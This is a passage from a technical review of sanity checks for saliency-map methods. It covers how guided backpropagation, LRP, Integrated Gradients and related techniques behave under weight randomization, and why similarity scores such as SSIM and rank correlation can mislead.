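This rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries at every layer. In an example with two units per layer, every layer has the same matrix, with columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). Class A starts with relevance (1, 0) and class B with (0, 1). For comparison, the table also shows the results with −0.4 in place of 0.4.

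| Layers passed | Non-negative, class A | Non-negative, class B | Signed, class A | Signed, class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) | (0.70, 0.30) | (−0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.37, 0.39) | (−0.52, 0.24) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | (0.10, 0.35) | (−0.46, −0.01) |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) | (−0.07, 0.24) | (−0.32, −0.15) |

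After four layers, the non-negative maps for the two classes are nearly the same, while the signed maps still point in clearly different directions. The columns of a non-negative matrix span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix gives mixtures of those columns, which lie inside the cone, so the cone narrows with each layer until it is almost a line.

In the limit, the product is a rank-one matrix $C = c\,\gamma^{T}$, where $c$ and $\gamma$ are fixed vectors. For any starting relevance $v$, the result is $Cv = (\gamma \cdot v)\,c$, so the class can change only the scale or sign of $c$. Researchers normalize saliency maps before displaying them, which removes the scale too. The theorem requires the matrices to converge to a limit with no zero column and no two columns at right angles. The identity matrix, for example, does not mix its inputs, and multiplying it by itself never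 converges to rank one. In a simulation with matrices shaped like the layers of VGG-16, products of non-negative matrices converged to a single direction, up to rounding error, after seven multiplications. Convolutions converge more slowly than fully connected layers because each one mixes only neighbouring locations.

Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) use this rule, so the theorem applies to them. Other versions of LRP also pass back negative contributions. The most common of these, which gives positive contributions twice the weight of negative ones, still converged in experiments. Sixt and colleagues gave a separate argument for PatternNet, which replaces the weights with estimated signal directions. For the related method PatternAttribution, they combined theory and measurement.

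Unlike the other methods, DeepLIFT, which traces how the output differs from the output for a reference image, did not converge. It keeps positive and negative relevance apart, but in linear layers it lets each feed into the other through negative weights. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged too, which supports their explanation.

The theorem does not apply to guided backpropagation. Its weight matrices keep their negative entries, and the extra ReLU in the backward pass makes the process nonlinear, so the map is not a fixed product of matrices. Sixt and colleagues described this as a different failure and referred to Nie and colleagues for the theory. For trained networks, the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the class is therefore well documented but not proved.

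### Measurements on later layers

Sixt and colleagues tested the methods on 200 validation images, using a small network trained on the CIFAR-10 image collection, and VGG-16 and ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They compared the map for the true class with the map for a random class. SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. Sixt and colleagues also randomized VGG-16 from the last layer downwards. The methods split into the same groups, and guided backpropagation's maps stayed identical when the last layer became random.

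They also replaced the relevance at a late layer with pairs of random vectors, sent each pair back through the network, and measured the angle between the results. Apart from DeepLIFT and a version of LRP equivalent to gradient times input, nearly all methods reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, so the results pointed in almost the same direction whatever the later layers supplied.

In a footnote to the same paper, Sixt and colleagues report that their guided backpropagation maps differed from those in the 2018 study's ImageNet cascade. They confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the maps identical when the randomization reached the early layers. The 2018 study's finding that the maps didn't change, however much of the network was random, was therefore partly due to a programming error. Sixt and colleagues didn't say whether the bug also affected the MNIST results, on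 which Yona and Greenfeld relied. If it did, the bug caused part of the contrast that Yona and Greenfeld attributed to the task.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) returned to the question in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. To simulate a bug that accidentally resets some of a model's weights, they reinitialized VGG-16 from the top layer downwards. Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, Deep Taylor Decomposition, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and a version of LRP were invariant to the weights of the higher layers, both by eye and by similarity scores. An engineer could not use these maps to notice that the top of the network had been reset. Because this claim covers only the higher layers and no longer the whole model, the custom tasks do not contradict it.

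### Maps from differently trained networks

Some researchers had already seen guided backpropagation's maps change when networks were trained on ordinary photographs. In an appendix to *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019) compared the maps for ResNets that were untrained, trained normally, or trained on images with small perturbations designed to cause mistakes. The maps looked very different across all three, so the researchers concluded that the method depends on the model's parameters, contrary to the 2018 result. They accepted that it lacks class sensitivity, but this did not matter for comparing what different networks respond to.

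Itazuri and colleagues used the method to make a prediction they could test. The maps for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 showed strong edges but little fine texture, such as a dog's hair. They then tested both networks on images that kept their outlines but had their textures replaced. The normally trained network was more accurate on standard images (75.8 against 71.5 percent) but less accurate on the altered ones (6.9 against 11.1 percent). The maps had pointed to a real difference between the networks, although they can't explain why either network chose one class over another.

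In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues used 190 pictures of clothes from Fashion-MNIST to quantitatively compare the maps from a network trained on such pictures with those from networks trained on something else.

| Other network trained on | SSIM, vanilla gradient | SSIM, guided backpropagation | Rank correlation, vanilla gradient | Rank correlation, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
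| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Birds and dogs | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| ImageNet (VGG-16) | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

Guided backpropagation's maps resemble each other more than the vanilla gradient's do, as expected of a method that partly reconstructs its input. But their rank correlation is at most 0.51, far below the correlation of 1 that full independence would produce.

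The same study trained a network on birds in front of sky and dogs in front of a bamboo forest. The network learned to use the backgrounds, reaching 97 percent accuracy on backgrounds without animals. Guided backpropagation matched a mask of the background about as well as the vanilla gradient did, with SSIM scores of 0.58 and 0.62. Under a second mask, the scores were 0.82 and 0.83. The second pair of scores is weak evidence, because the mask weights the background by the method's own map of the background without the animal, and an edge detector would also score well.

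### How a map can change and still ignore the class

These results suggest an untested explanation for the custom tasks. A network fine-tuned on the pairs of photographs needs features for the five classes that can be the label, but it doesn't need to distinguish a baboon from a payphone. Training could therefore produce convolutional filters that no longer fire on most of the irrelevant photographs. In Nie and colleagues' terms, the baboon would fall into a dead zone. Guided backpropagation would then return a partial copy of the picture, with the espresso but without the baboon, as Yona and Greenfeld observed. However, it might return the same copy for "gondola" as for "espresso".

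The digits with added shapes could work the same way. A network trained to recognize shapes can suppress curved pen strokes, and one trained to recognize digits can suppress long straight lines. The two networks would then produce different maps, though each network's map could still be the same for every class.

The BlockMNIST experiment by Shah and colleagues counts against a general version of this explanation. Guided backpropagation highlighted the uninformative square pattern along with the digit even though the network never needed the pattern, so training does not always remove what the network doesn't need.

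### Grids with several learned classes

The network can't take this shortcut when a picture contains several classes it must recognize, because it can't discard any of them. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) used such pictures in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*: two-by-two grids of ImageNet photographs, each from a different class. They chose only photographs that the network classified with at least 99 percent confidence, and computed 2,000 maps per method for VGG-11 and ResNet-18. A map's score is the share of its positive values that falls on the photograph of the explained class. A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform one scores 0.25.

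Guided backpropagation did poorly on pixel-level maps, as did the vanilla gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Their positive values were almost as likely to lie outside the correct photograph as inside it. The extended version of the study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), found the same trends in larger networks such as VGG-19 and ResNet-152. In those networks, LRP could outperform every other method, but only with carefully chosen rules.

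A low score can have different causes. If a method gives the same map for all four classes, its four scores are shares of one total, so they add up to 1 and average 0.25. A class-sensitive method that scatters its values evenly over the grid also averages about 0.25. Guided backpropagation may be failing for the first reason and the vanilla gradient for the second. A low score can also come from the network rather than the method, since in an ordinary network every photograph can influence every class score. For example, if a grid contains two breeds of dog, features of one dog can raise the class score for the other breed.

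Rao and colleagues removed this influence in a second test by giving each photograph its own connection to the output. Guided backpropagation and the other gradient methods then became nearly perfect, because no signal can flow back from a score to a photograph that isn't connected to it. Grad-CAM, which had passed the 2018 tests, did worse. When the same class appeared in two corners, it highlighted both, although only one could affect the score.

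This second test is an extreme case of what training may do to the pairs. When nothing connects a photograph to the output, guided backpropagation leaves it out of the map, whether or not the method depends on the class. The ordinary grids also fit this explanation, because the network has kept its filters for all four photographs and the map no longer singles one out. But the vanilla gradient followed the same pattern, with clean maps on the pairs and poor scores on the grids, so the difference between the two experiments may come partly from the networks, the pictures or the few maps that Yona and Greenfeld displayed.

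### The missing experiment

The direct test is to take a picture from the custom tasks, such as one of an espresso and a baboon, compute the maps for all five labels, and measure how similar they are. One could also randomize only the last layer of the fine-tuned network. If the explanation is right, guided backpropagation should show the espresso in nearly the same way in every map. The vanilla gradient should go through the same tests for comparison, since even a faithful map may keep some of its structure when only the last layer changes.

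The pairs have a drawback here, because nobody knows what a correct map for "gondola" looks like when the picture contains no gondola. The digits with added shapes would allow a cleaner design. A single network could be trained to identify both the digit and the shape using the same convolutional layers. It would have to keep the filters for both objects, but the correct map should move from one object to the other depending on which answer is explained. If guided backpropagation's map also moved this way, its insensitivity to the class would itself depend on the task. If the map kept showing both objects, the switch that Yona and Greenfeld saw between their two networks would have come from the filters rather than the class.

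## Signs, blank pixels and the kind of data

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, which both multiply by the input, had mixed results in the 2018 sanity checks. Much of the similarity between their maps for trained and random networks came from blank areas in the images and from how researchers scored and displayed the maps.

### Two choices in the first analysis

In the workshop version of their study, Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity only by rank correlation, and they took the absolute value of every map before computing it. In *A Note About*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, argued that their method looked insensitive because the study ignored signs and counted pixels that score zero for every network.

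Integrated Gradients multiplies by $x - \bar{x}$, so a pixel with the same value as the baseline always scores zero. The baseline was black, and nearly 80 percent of a typical MNIST image is also black. Any two maps of the same image therefore agree exactly on about four fifths of their pixels, whatever the networks have learned.

Sundararajan and Taly measured the effect by running a cascading randomization on a convolutional network with three hidden layers, trained on MNIST. They averaged over 50 randomly chosen images.

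| Comparison of the maps | Rank correlation as the weights become random |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | stays near 1.0 |
| Absolute values, nonzero pixels only | about 0.4 |
| Signed values, all pixels | falls to 0.0 |

On the nonzero pixels, the drop came as soon as the output layer was randomized. Sundararajan and Taly tested only Integrated Gradients on MNIST, though they thought the same problems probably affected other methods and tasks. They claimed only that the workshop paper hadn't shown the method to be untrustworthy.

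### A mostly black image

A small example shows how strongly blank pixels affect the scores. Two linear models with unrelated weights are given the same image of 20 pixels, 16 of them black and four with brightness 1. With a black baseline, each pixel's Integrated Gradients score is its brightness times its weight.

| | Bright pixel 1 | Bright pixel 2 | Bright pixel 3 | Bright pixel 4 | Each of the 16 black pixels |
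|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map for model A | 1 | −2 | 3 | −4 | 0 |
| Map for model B | 2 | 4 | −1 | −3 | 0 |

On the four bright pixels, the rank correlation of the absolute values is exactly 0. Over all 20 pixels it is 0.98, because the black pixels are at the bottom of both rankings and the bright ones are at the top. When the signs are kept, the correlation over all 20 pixels is 0.003, because the black pixels are in the middle of both rankings, between the negative and positive scores, and no longer raise the correlation.

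The same calculation works for a large image. Let $f$ be the fraction of pixels that score zero in both maps, and suppose that the other absolute scores are unrelated. If ranks run from 0 to 1, the blank pixels all have rank $f/2$ and the others spread evenly between $f$ and 1. The gap between the two groups is the same in both maps and adds $f(1-f)/4$ to the covariance and to each variance. The spread among the other pixels adds $(1-f)^3/12$ to each variance and nothing to the covariance. The rank correlation is therefore

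$$\rho = \frac{3f}{3f + (1-f)^2}$$

which gives 0.86 if half the pixels are blank and 0.98 if 80 percent are. This fits a simulation by Sundararajan and Taly, in which pairs of random positive vectors, each as long as an MNIST image, had a correlation above 0.8 when they shared zeros in half their positions.

Keeping the signs solves the problem only if a map has both positive and negative scores. If nearly all of them are positive, the blank pixels rank at the bottom again.

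Maps without negative scores can make other measures misleading too, even if no pixel is blank. The maps (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) rank their pixels in opposite orders, yet their cosine similarity is 0.99. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a vision transformer, the model's built-in explanation was a smooth map with no negative values. After full randomization, its cosine similarity with the original was still 0.963, but the rank correlation between patches had turned negative, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 10.9 percent, about what chance would give. Integrated Gradients changed the most by cosine similarity, which fell to 0.628.

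### How the conference paper answered

The conference version of the 2018 study came out four months after the note and addressed the concerns raised in it. Adebayo and colleagues added the signed rank correlation and drew the maps both in absolute values and with different colours for positive and negative scores. They presented the Integrated Gradients result as a conflict between what people see in the maps and what the signed rank correlation measures.

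This answered the objection about signs, but all of their measures still included the blank pixels. Integrated Gradients also scored high on SSIM and the histogram-of-gradients measure, however, which they computed on signed maps of photographs, and photographs are rarely mostly black. The two choices that Sundararajan and Taly identified therefore explain the result on MNIST much better than the result on photographs.

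### The input as a factor in the map

Even on nonzero pixels, the correlation of absolute values fell only to about 0.4. Sundararajan and Taly attribute this to multiplying the gradient by the image. Once the output layer is random, the gradient is effectively random too, so the map is the image times a random vector. When they compared pairs of such products directly, the average correlation was 0.424 (99 percent confidence interval 0.413 to 0.437).

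This agrees with the 2018 experiment on ImageNet pictures, in which an image $x$ dominated its products with two random vectors, $x \odot u$ and $x \odot v$. Taking logarithms shows why:

$$\log |x_i u_i| = \log |x_i| + \log |u_i|$$

The first term is the same in both maps and the second is pure noise. The correlation between the two log maps is therefore

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\log |x|)}{\text{Var}(\log |x|) + \text{Var}(\log |u|)}$$

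where the variances run over the nonzero pixels. If brightness varies as much as the weights on this scale, the correlation is 0.5 without any learning. Larger random vectors don't lower it, because multiplying all of $u$ by a constant only shifts its logarithm.

Adebayo and colleagues' formula for Integrated Gradients on a linear model, $(x - \bar{x}) \odot w/2$, has an extra factor of one half. The gradient is $w$ everywhere on the path, so the correct map is $(x - \bar{x}) \odot w$. The error doesn't affect their argument, because halving every score doesn't change the picture.

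A reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues thought the main problem was instead that methods that multiply by the input give the value zero a special role. On MNIST this makes some sense, since zero means no stroke. In a photograph, zero means black, and the reviewer saw no reason to treat black differently from grey or white. For example, if a classifier recognizes a crow by its black feathers, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the blackest feathers no credit.

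The random-vector experiment describes the map of an untrained network, but not that of a trained one. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, pointed out that a trained network's gradient is related to the image. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the class score, and more generally $f(\lambda x) = \lambda f(x)$ for positive $\lambda$. Differentiating with respect to $\lambda$ at $\lambda = 1$ gives

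$$x \cdot \nabla f(x) = f(x)$$

so the scores of gradient times input add up to the class score. Training makes the score of the chosen class large, and the gradient then has to line up with the image to some extent.

Gupta and Arora used this to build a version that keeps the multiplier and still passes. They computed gradient times input for every class and let the classes compete for each pixel. A positive score stays in the map only if no other class gives that pixel a higher one, and a negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. In a random network, any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes is equally likely to win a pixel, so the map for the chosen class should be almost empty. With VGG-19, the map did become almost blank when they randomized any single layer. But this version passes mainly because the competition deletes most of a random network's map, which doesn't prove that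 the pixels it keeps for a trained network are the right ones.

The image's structure can also appear in a map without any multiplication. LIME and KernelSHAP score groups of neighbouring pixels, and the software uses the image to draw the borders of these groups. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), their maps kept a histogram-of-gradients correlation of about 0.86 after full randomization of two networks, although their rank correlation was low.

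### Images and text

The simplest way to measure the multiplier's effect is to remove it. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) compared Integrated Gradients with a version that leaves out the factor $x - \bar{x}$ and returns only the average gradient along the path. Under cascading randomization of an Inception network, the maps without the multiplier looked random from the third layer on, while those with it still showed the picture. SSIM without the multiplier was almost half its value with the multiplier.

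They then did the same with BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Here both versions changed as soon as the first layer was randomized, and the median cosine similarity with the original scores was close to zero.

Their explanation concerns how text enters a network. A pixel is one number, or three in colour, but BERT represents each token (a word or part of a word) by a vector of several hundred numbers called an embedding. Nobody can read those numbers one by one, so Kokhlikyan and colleagues added up their scores to get one score per token:

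$$s = \sum_d (e_d - \bar{e}_d)\, g_d$$

Here $e$ is the token's embedding, $\bar{e}$ is the baseline and $g$ is the average gradient. If the entries of $g$ are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $c$, then $s$ has mean zero and standard deviation $c \lVert e - \bar{e} \rVert$. The positive and negative terms largely cancel, and the multiplier $e - \bar{e}$ affects the spread of $s$ only through its length. If that length is similar for most tokens, the multiplier leaves no visible pattern. In an image, each pixel's score is a sum of very few terms, so a bright pixel stays prominent.

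The contrast between images and text is less clear than it looks, because the two experiments used different measures. Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared the image maps with SSIM and the text scores with cosine similarity, which is close to zero whenever the signs are random. When they computed the rank correlation for Inception, it also fell to nearly zero after the first step, with or without the multiplier, so images and text behaved alike on that measure. The samples were also small, with ten randomizations per layer and a check on ten inputs. In addition, an image network differs from BERT in much more than its data.

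Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommended looking at maps both with and without the multiplier. Without it, the scores no longer add up to the change in the output, and the map measures sensitivity instead of contribution.

### A weather model

The most recent evidence comes from weather forecasting, where Integrated Gradients did fairly well. In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) built a tool for inspecting forecasting models that represent the Earth as a graph. They tested the tool's explanations on a model that predicts the atmosphere from its state 6 and 12 hours earlier. They explained three sets of forecasts: temperature and rainfall during Hurricane Laura in 2020, 50 forecasts chosen at random, and the 50 with the largest errors, with at most ten of those from any one family of variables.

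Lucatelli and colleagues randomized all the weights at once, with five different seeds. They compared the trained model's maps with those of the random models, and the random models' maps with one another. The second comparison controls for the similarity that the architecture and the input produce by themselves. The trained model's maps were always less similar to the random models' maps than those were to one another, and were almost uncorrelated with the spatial pattern of the input. The results held for both the random and the worst forecasts, and gradient times input did about as well.

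Lucatelli and colleagues made several choices that avoided the problems seen on MNIST. They used the average climate as the baseline, so the multiplier measures how far conditions depart from normal, and it makes sense for normal conditions to score zero. They kept the signs of the maps. They also replaced the rank correlation with Pearson's correlation. Each forecast depends mostly on nearby points, so a huge number of scores are close to zero, and these would have inflated the rank correlation, as the black pixels did on MNIST.

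They did not vary these choices one at a time, so nobody can tell which ones mattered. Their results also come from a single trained model. *GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) provides similar but less detailed evidence from Aurora, another weather model. It reported that full randomization removed the learned structure from the maps.

### Confounding or faulty measurement

Yona and Greenfeld attributed misleading sanity-check results to the task, but they tested no method that multiplies by the input, as Integrated Gradients does. To test whether their explanation also holds for Integrated Gradients, we can look at what change reverses its result. The measurement was at fault if computing a different score from the same maps is enough, whereas the task was at fault if the reversal requires new images or newly trained networks.

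By this standard, dropping the signs was a flaw in the measurement. Keeping them lowered the correlation from nearly 1 to 0, with the same networks, images and maps. But not every method passes when the signs are kept. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the signed rank correlation, and a method called SplitLRP still scored about 1.00 after randomization.

Either leaving blank pixels out of the score or testing on images with few black pixels is enough to lower the correlation. The blank pixels also fit Yona and Greenfeld's argument better than their own example, the digit. If a correct map shows how much each pixel contributes compared with black, a black pixel contributes nothing in any network, so the correct maps for a trained and an untrained network must agree there. For the digit, Yona and Greenfeld could only argue that the correct maps might be similar. However, the agreement on black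 pixels depends only on the images, so a custom task that changes the labels but keeps the black background would not remove it.

The weather model similarly has a direct connection that copies the latest value of the predicted variable at the target point to the output. That value affects the forecast whether the other weights are trained or random, so part of the correct map should survive randomization.

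The outline of a bird in the map of a photograph is harder to attribute to discarded signs or blank pixels, because it also appears in signed maps and on images with few blank pixels. It appears because the method multiplies the gradient by the input. A bright pixel can contribute more than a dim one with the same gradient, so a map of contributions should show some of the image. But a visible bird is therefore not evidence that the network learned to recognize birds.

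### What a viewer sees

A better similarity score doesn't help someone who judges the maps by eye. In an unsigned map, a stroke that counts for the digit looks the same as one that counts against it, so the map of a random network still shows a clean 8. When Sundararajan and Taly drew signed maps, whole strokes had one sign for the trained network but broke up into positive and negative pieces for the random ones. *GeoXplain* uses signed colours by default.

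Signed colours may not be enough to prevent a misreading. In the label randomization test by Adebayo and colleagues, the digit was still plainly visible in signed maps for a network trained on shuffled labels. They thought an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

Pictures also don't show the size of the scores, because the software stretches every map to the full range of brightness. Sundararajan and Taly printed the sum of the scores under each map, and it approached zero as the weights became random. Adebayo and colleagues replied in a footnote that leaving this out would not change how people perceive the pictures. Neither group tested this on viewers, and Sundararajan and Taly acknowledged that how people interpret the difference needed more work. An experiment could show people signed and unsigned maps, with and without the sum, and ask which came from a trained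 network.

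## How the weights are randomized and how the maps are compared

Researchers can design a task so that the correct maps for a trained and an untrained network are likely to differ. Even then, a faithful method may do badly in a randomization test if the similarity score favours noise, or if part of the network keeps its trained weights and affects the map. Binder and colleagues described both problems in 2022, after noticing that the test ranked saliency methods very differently from another common test.

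### The disagreement with occlusion tests

In an occlusion test, the experimenter covers the parts of an image that a saliency map scores highest and measures how far the network's output falls. If the map has found the pixels the network relies on, the output should fall quickly. Binder and colleagues ran this test on trained ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 networks, using the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. For each map, they picked the 30 square patches with the highest average score and replaced them one by one with the same patches from a blurred copy of the image.

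Guided backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did much better than the vanilla gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. But when Binder and colleagues randomized the same networks from the top down and compared the maps with SSIM, guided backpropagation and the LRP variants did worse than those three methods.

Binder and colleagues acknowledged that occlusion is an imperfect standard. A partly blurred photograph is an implausible input, and covering the patches differently would change the measurements. *XU-RS* (2026) makes a similar point about language models: the output may change because the replacement is unfamiliar, not because the replaced part was important. Binder and colleagues chose blurring to reduce this problem, since blurring removes texture but keeps the colours. They also pointed out that an occlusion test at least examines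 the trained network, while cascading randomization produces networks that nobody would use.

The blur may have helped guided backpropagation, though. Blurring changes a patch most where it has sharp edges, and guided backpropagation behaves much like an edge detector. Binder and colleagues did not test a plain edge detector, which might also have done well. Their result is good evidence that guided backpropagation finds regions that matter to the network, but weaker evidence that it does so by using what the network has learned.

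### Why noise gets the best score

SSIM multiplies a factor for brightness by a factor for how two windows vary together, and a method does better in the test the lower the product is. Let $p$ be a window of the map for the trained network and $q$ the same window of the map for the randomized one. The second factor is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{pq} + C_2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_q^2 + C_2}$$

The brightness factor is never larger than 1 in absolute value. If the covariance $\sigma_{pq}$ can't be negative, the second factor is smallest when the covariance is zero, which gives

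$$|\text{SSIM}(p, q)| \le \frac{C_2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_q^2 + C_2}$$

For example, this bound is 0.009 when the variances are 0.05 and $C_2 = 0.0009$. If the two windows had a correlation of 0.5 instead, the second factor would be about 0.5.

Independent noise has zero covariance, so a method that returned a new random picture every time would get close to the best possible score. Binder and colleagues proved similar results for the rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between normalized maps. Zero-mean noise scores 2 on the mean squared difference, and the vanilla gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to 2 in their experiments. Choosing another similarity score is therefore not enough to fix the problem. *Playing the network backward* dropped SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues, but kept the rank correlation, which has the same weakness.

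The vanilla gradient always returns the same map for the same network and image. But in deep ReLU networks the derivative varies so erratically that its statistics resemble noise, and Binder and colleagues thought this explained its good scores. The map can still be an accurate measure of sensitivity, but the scores can't be used to distinguish it from the output of a method that uses the weights only to seed a random number generator. Such a method would always pass because it would produce a new, meaningless map for every network.

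In the conference version of their paper, Binder and colleagues warned that this could also affect the design of new methods. A developer who adjusts a method's settings to make its maps change as much as possible under randomization may end up with the noisiest settings.

### What survives below the random layers

Cascading randomization starts at the output, so the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the test. The network is then $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower layers and $g$ is the random upper ones. If $\phi$ does not depend on a pixel, neither does the network's output, whatever $g$ is. A faithful method should therefore give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomization, so the two maps must partly agree.

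Binder and colleagues illustrated this by randomizing everything above the twelfth layer of a VGG-16 five times. In photographs of a tench, a golf ball and a church, LRP still highlighted the outlines of the fish and the ball after randomization and assigned little relevance to the lake and the grass. Smooth surfaces like these already had little relevance to the activations of the twelfth layer.

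This doesn't explain why the gradient methods get so much lower similarity scores. By the chain rule, the vanilla gradient is also zero for any pixel that $\phi$ ignores, so its maps must also match at those pixels. The difference must come from the other pixels, and noise could explain it there.

A second reason for agreement applies to networks with skip connections, such as ResNets. A skip connection copies the input of a block of layers and adds it to the block's output, bypassing the weights in between. Binder and colleagues approximated such a network as

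$$\hat{f}(x; \theta_R) = A(x; \theta_R) + B(x)$$

where $\theta_R$ are the randomized weights and $B(x)$ does not depend on them. If a method explains a sum by adding the maps of its parts, the map for $B(x)$ has to survive. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of a ResNet-34, its 1,000 class scores still correlated clearly with the original ones. For one late layer, they used LRP to split the map into two parts. The part from the skip connection hardly changed. The part from the weights changed a great deal, but it was too weak to alter the whole map much.

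The third reason holds for any ReLU network. Consider a neuron just above the trained layers, with random weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. Some of its inputs, the set $X_L$, are large, and each is at least $K$ times as large as any input in another set, $X_S$. Suppose the large inputs together make a positive contribution to the neuron. Binder and colleagues proved that the probability that the small inputs contribute at least as much is no more than

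$$P(Z \ge K) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi} \arctan\left(\frac{K}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{|X_S|}{|X_L|}}$$

Here $Z$ follows a Cauchy distribution with scale $\gamma$, the distribution of the ratio of two normal variables with mean zero. If the large inputs are five times as large and the sets are the same size, the probability is $\frac{1}{2} - \arctan(5)/\pi$, or about 6.3 percent.

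Small inputs can make up for their size if there are more of them and we add their contributions together. If we compare the average contribution per input instead, $1/\gamma$ replaces $\gamma$, and extra small inputs make it harder for the small inputs to match the larger ones. The table gives the probabilities for both comparisons at $K = 5$.

| Small inputs for each large one | Small inputs contribute more in total | Small inputs contribute more on average |
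|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 9 | 17.2% | 2.1% |
| 25 | 25.0% | 1.3% |

The average corresponds to how bright a region looks in a saliency map, so a small object that strongly activates the trained layers will usually stay brighter than a large, dull background, regardless of the random weights in the layers above. Binder and colleagues also estimated the probabilities for the total from the activations of their three trained networks, and these were low as well. Because the random weights are as often negative as positive, the result concerns the size of the contributions and not their signs, which is another reason to keep the signs when comparing maps.

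The theorem concerns a single neuron. To extend it to saliency maps, Binder and colleagues needed methods that give higher scores to inputs that contribute more. They proved that gradient times input, Shapley values (which average an input's effect over all combinations of the other inputs) and one version of LRP have this property. The proof does not cover guided backpropagation, because that method never multiplies by the activations, and they only observed a similar pattern for it. Nie and colleagues' account, in which the early filters determine how much of the picture remains, explains guided backpropagation better.

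### Methods that ignore the last layer

Sixt and colleagues rejected most modified backpropagation methods because their maps did not depend on the later layers. The arguments about surviving structure only partly answer this objection, because they explain why two maps should have something in common but not why the maps should stay identical when the last layer is randomized.

Suppose a picture shows an espresso and a baboon. Each activates a different input of the last layer with a strength of 5, and the background activates nothing. If the class "espresso" has weights of 1 and −1 for these inputs, the espresso contributes 5 and the baboon −5. Random weights of −0.5 and 2 would change the contributions to −2.5 and 10. The background should stay blank in both maps, but a method that shows the two objects the same way both times fails to reflect this change. The theorem doesn't justify that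 failure, because both activations are equally strong and no skip connection bypasses the last layer.

The same applies to SplitLRP, whose maps hardly changed in *Hidden Monotonicity*. That test randomized only the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16, so the trained layers below should have preserved some of the map, but not all of it.

The objection is therefore sound for anyone who wants to know why a network chose one class over another. The occlusion results don't refute it, because most ImageNet photographs have one main object, and covering that object usually lowers the score of its class. A map that shows the object whichever class it is meant to explain can do very well in such a test.

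*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) defends a narrower use of these methods. It argues that their maps are more than importance scores and mainly show what input information the network uses in its decision. One experiment feeds normalized guided backpropagation maps back into the network as images and compares the last layer's contributions to the class score with the original ones. Identical contributions would score 1, and a negative score means the contributions changed by more than their original total size. The scores formed two clusters, one above zero and one below, so for many images the map alone did not reproduce the basis of the decision.

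### A yes-or-no check

Binder and colleagues agreed with the 2018 study's premise that changing a network's weights should change its predictions and therefore its saliency maps. But they advised researchers to use the similarity score only to decide whether randomization affects the maps at all, not to rank methods. They also recommended combining several kinds of tests.

Two suggested refinements are to compare the maps only on pixels that the lower layers respond to, and to leave out the part of a map that comes through skip connections. Both have to be adapted to each architecture, so the test would no longer work the same way for every network.

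Many researchers still expect a large change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a reporting checklist, says that a map "should change substantially" even when the weights are randomized layer by layer. The crop disease study *FedXCrop* (2026) judged SmoothGrad similarly, by randomizing a classifier from the top down and calculating the rank correlation between the new and original maps for 40 images from four apple classes.

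| Randomized so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also feature layer 18 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also feature layers 14 to 17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

SmoothGrad's correlation stayed high until the randomization reached feature layers 14 to 17, then fell to 0.26 when the whole network was random, so SmoothGrad passes if the check is treated as yes-or-no. *FedXCrop* concluded that it partly fails, because low-level image structure determines much of its map regardless of what the classifier learned. If that were the main reason, the correlation should have stayed high even when the whole network was random. The high values before the drop fit Binder and colleagues' argument better, since the trained layers below were still shaping the map.

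### Averaging over noisy inputs

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Their first version reduces the noise before comparing the maps. It adds random noise to the image $N$ times, computes a map for each noisy copy, and compares the averages:

$$\hat{q} = \rho\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i,\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{e}_i\right)$$

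Here $e_i$ is the map for the trained network, $\hat{e}_i$ the map for the randomized one, and $\rho$ a similarity score such as SSIM. They recommended 50 copies because the results changed little beyond that number.

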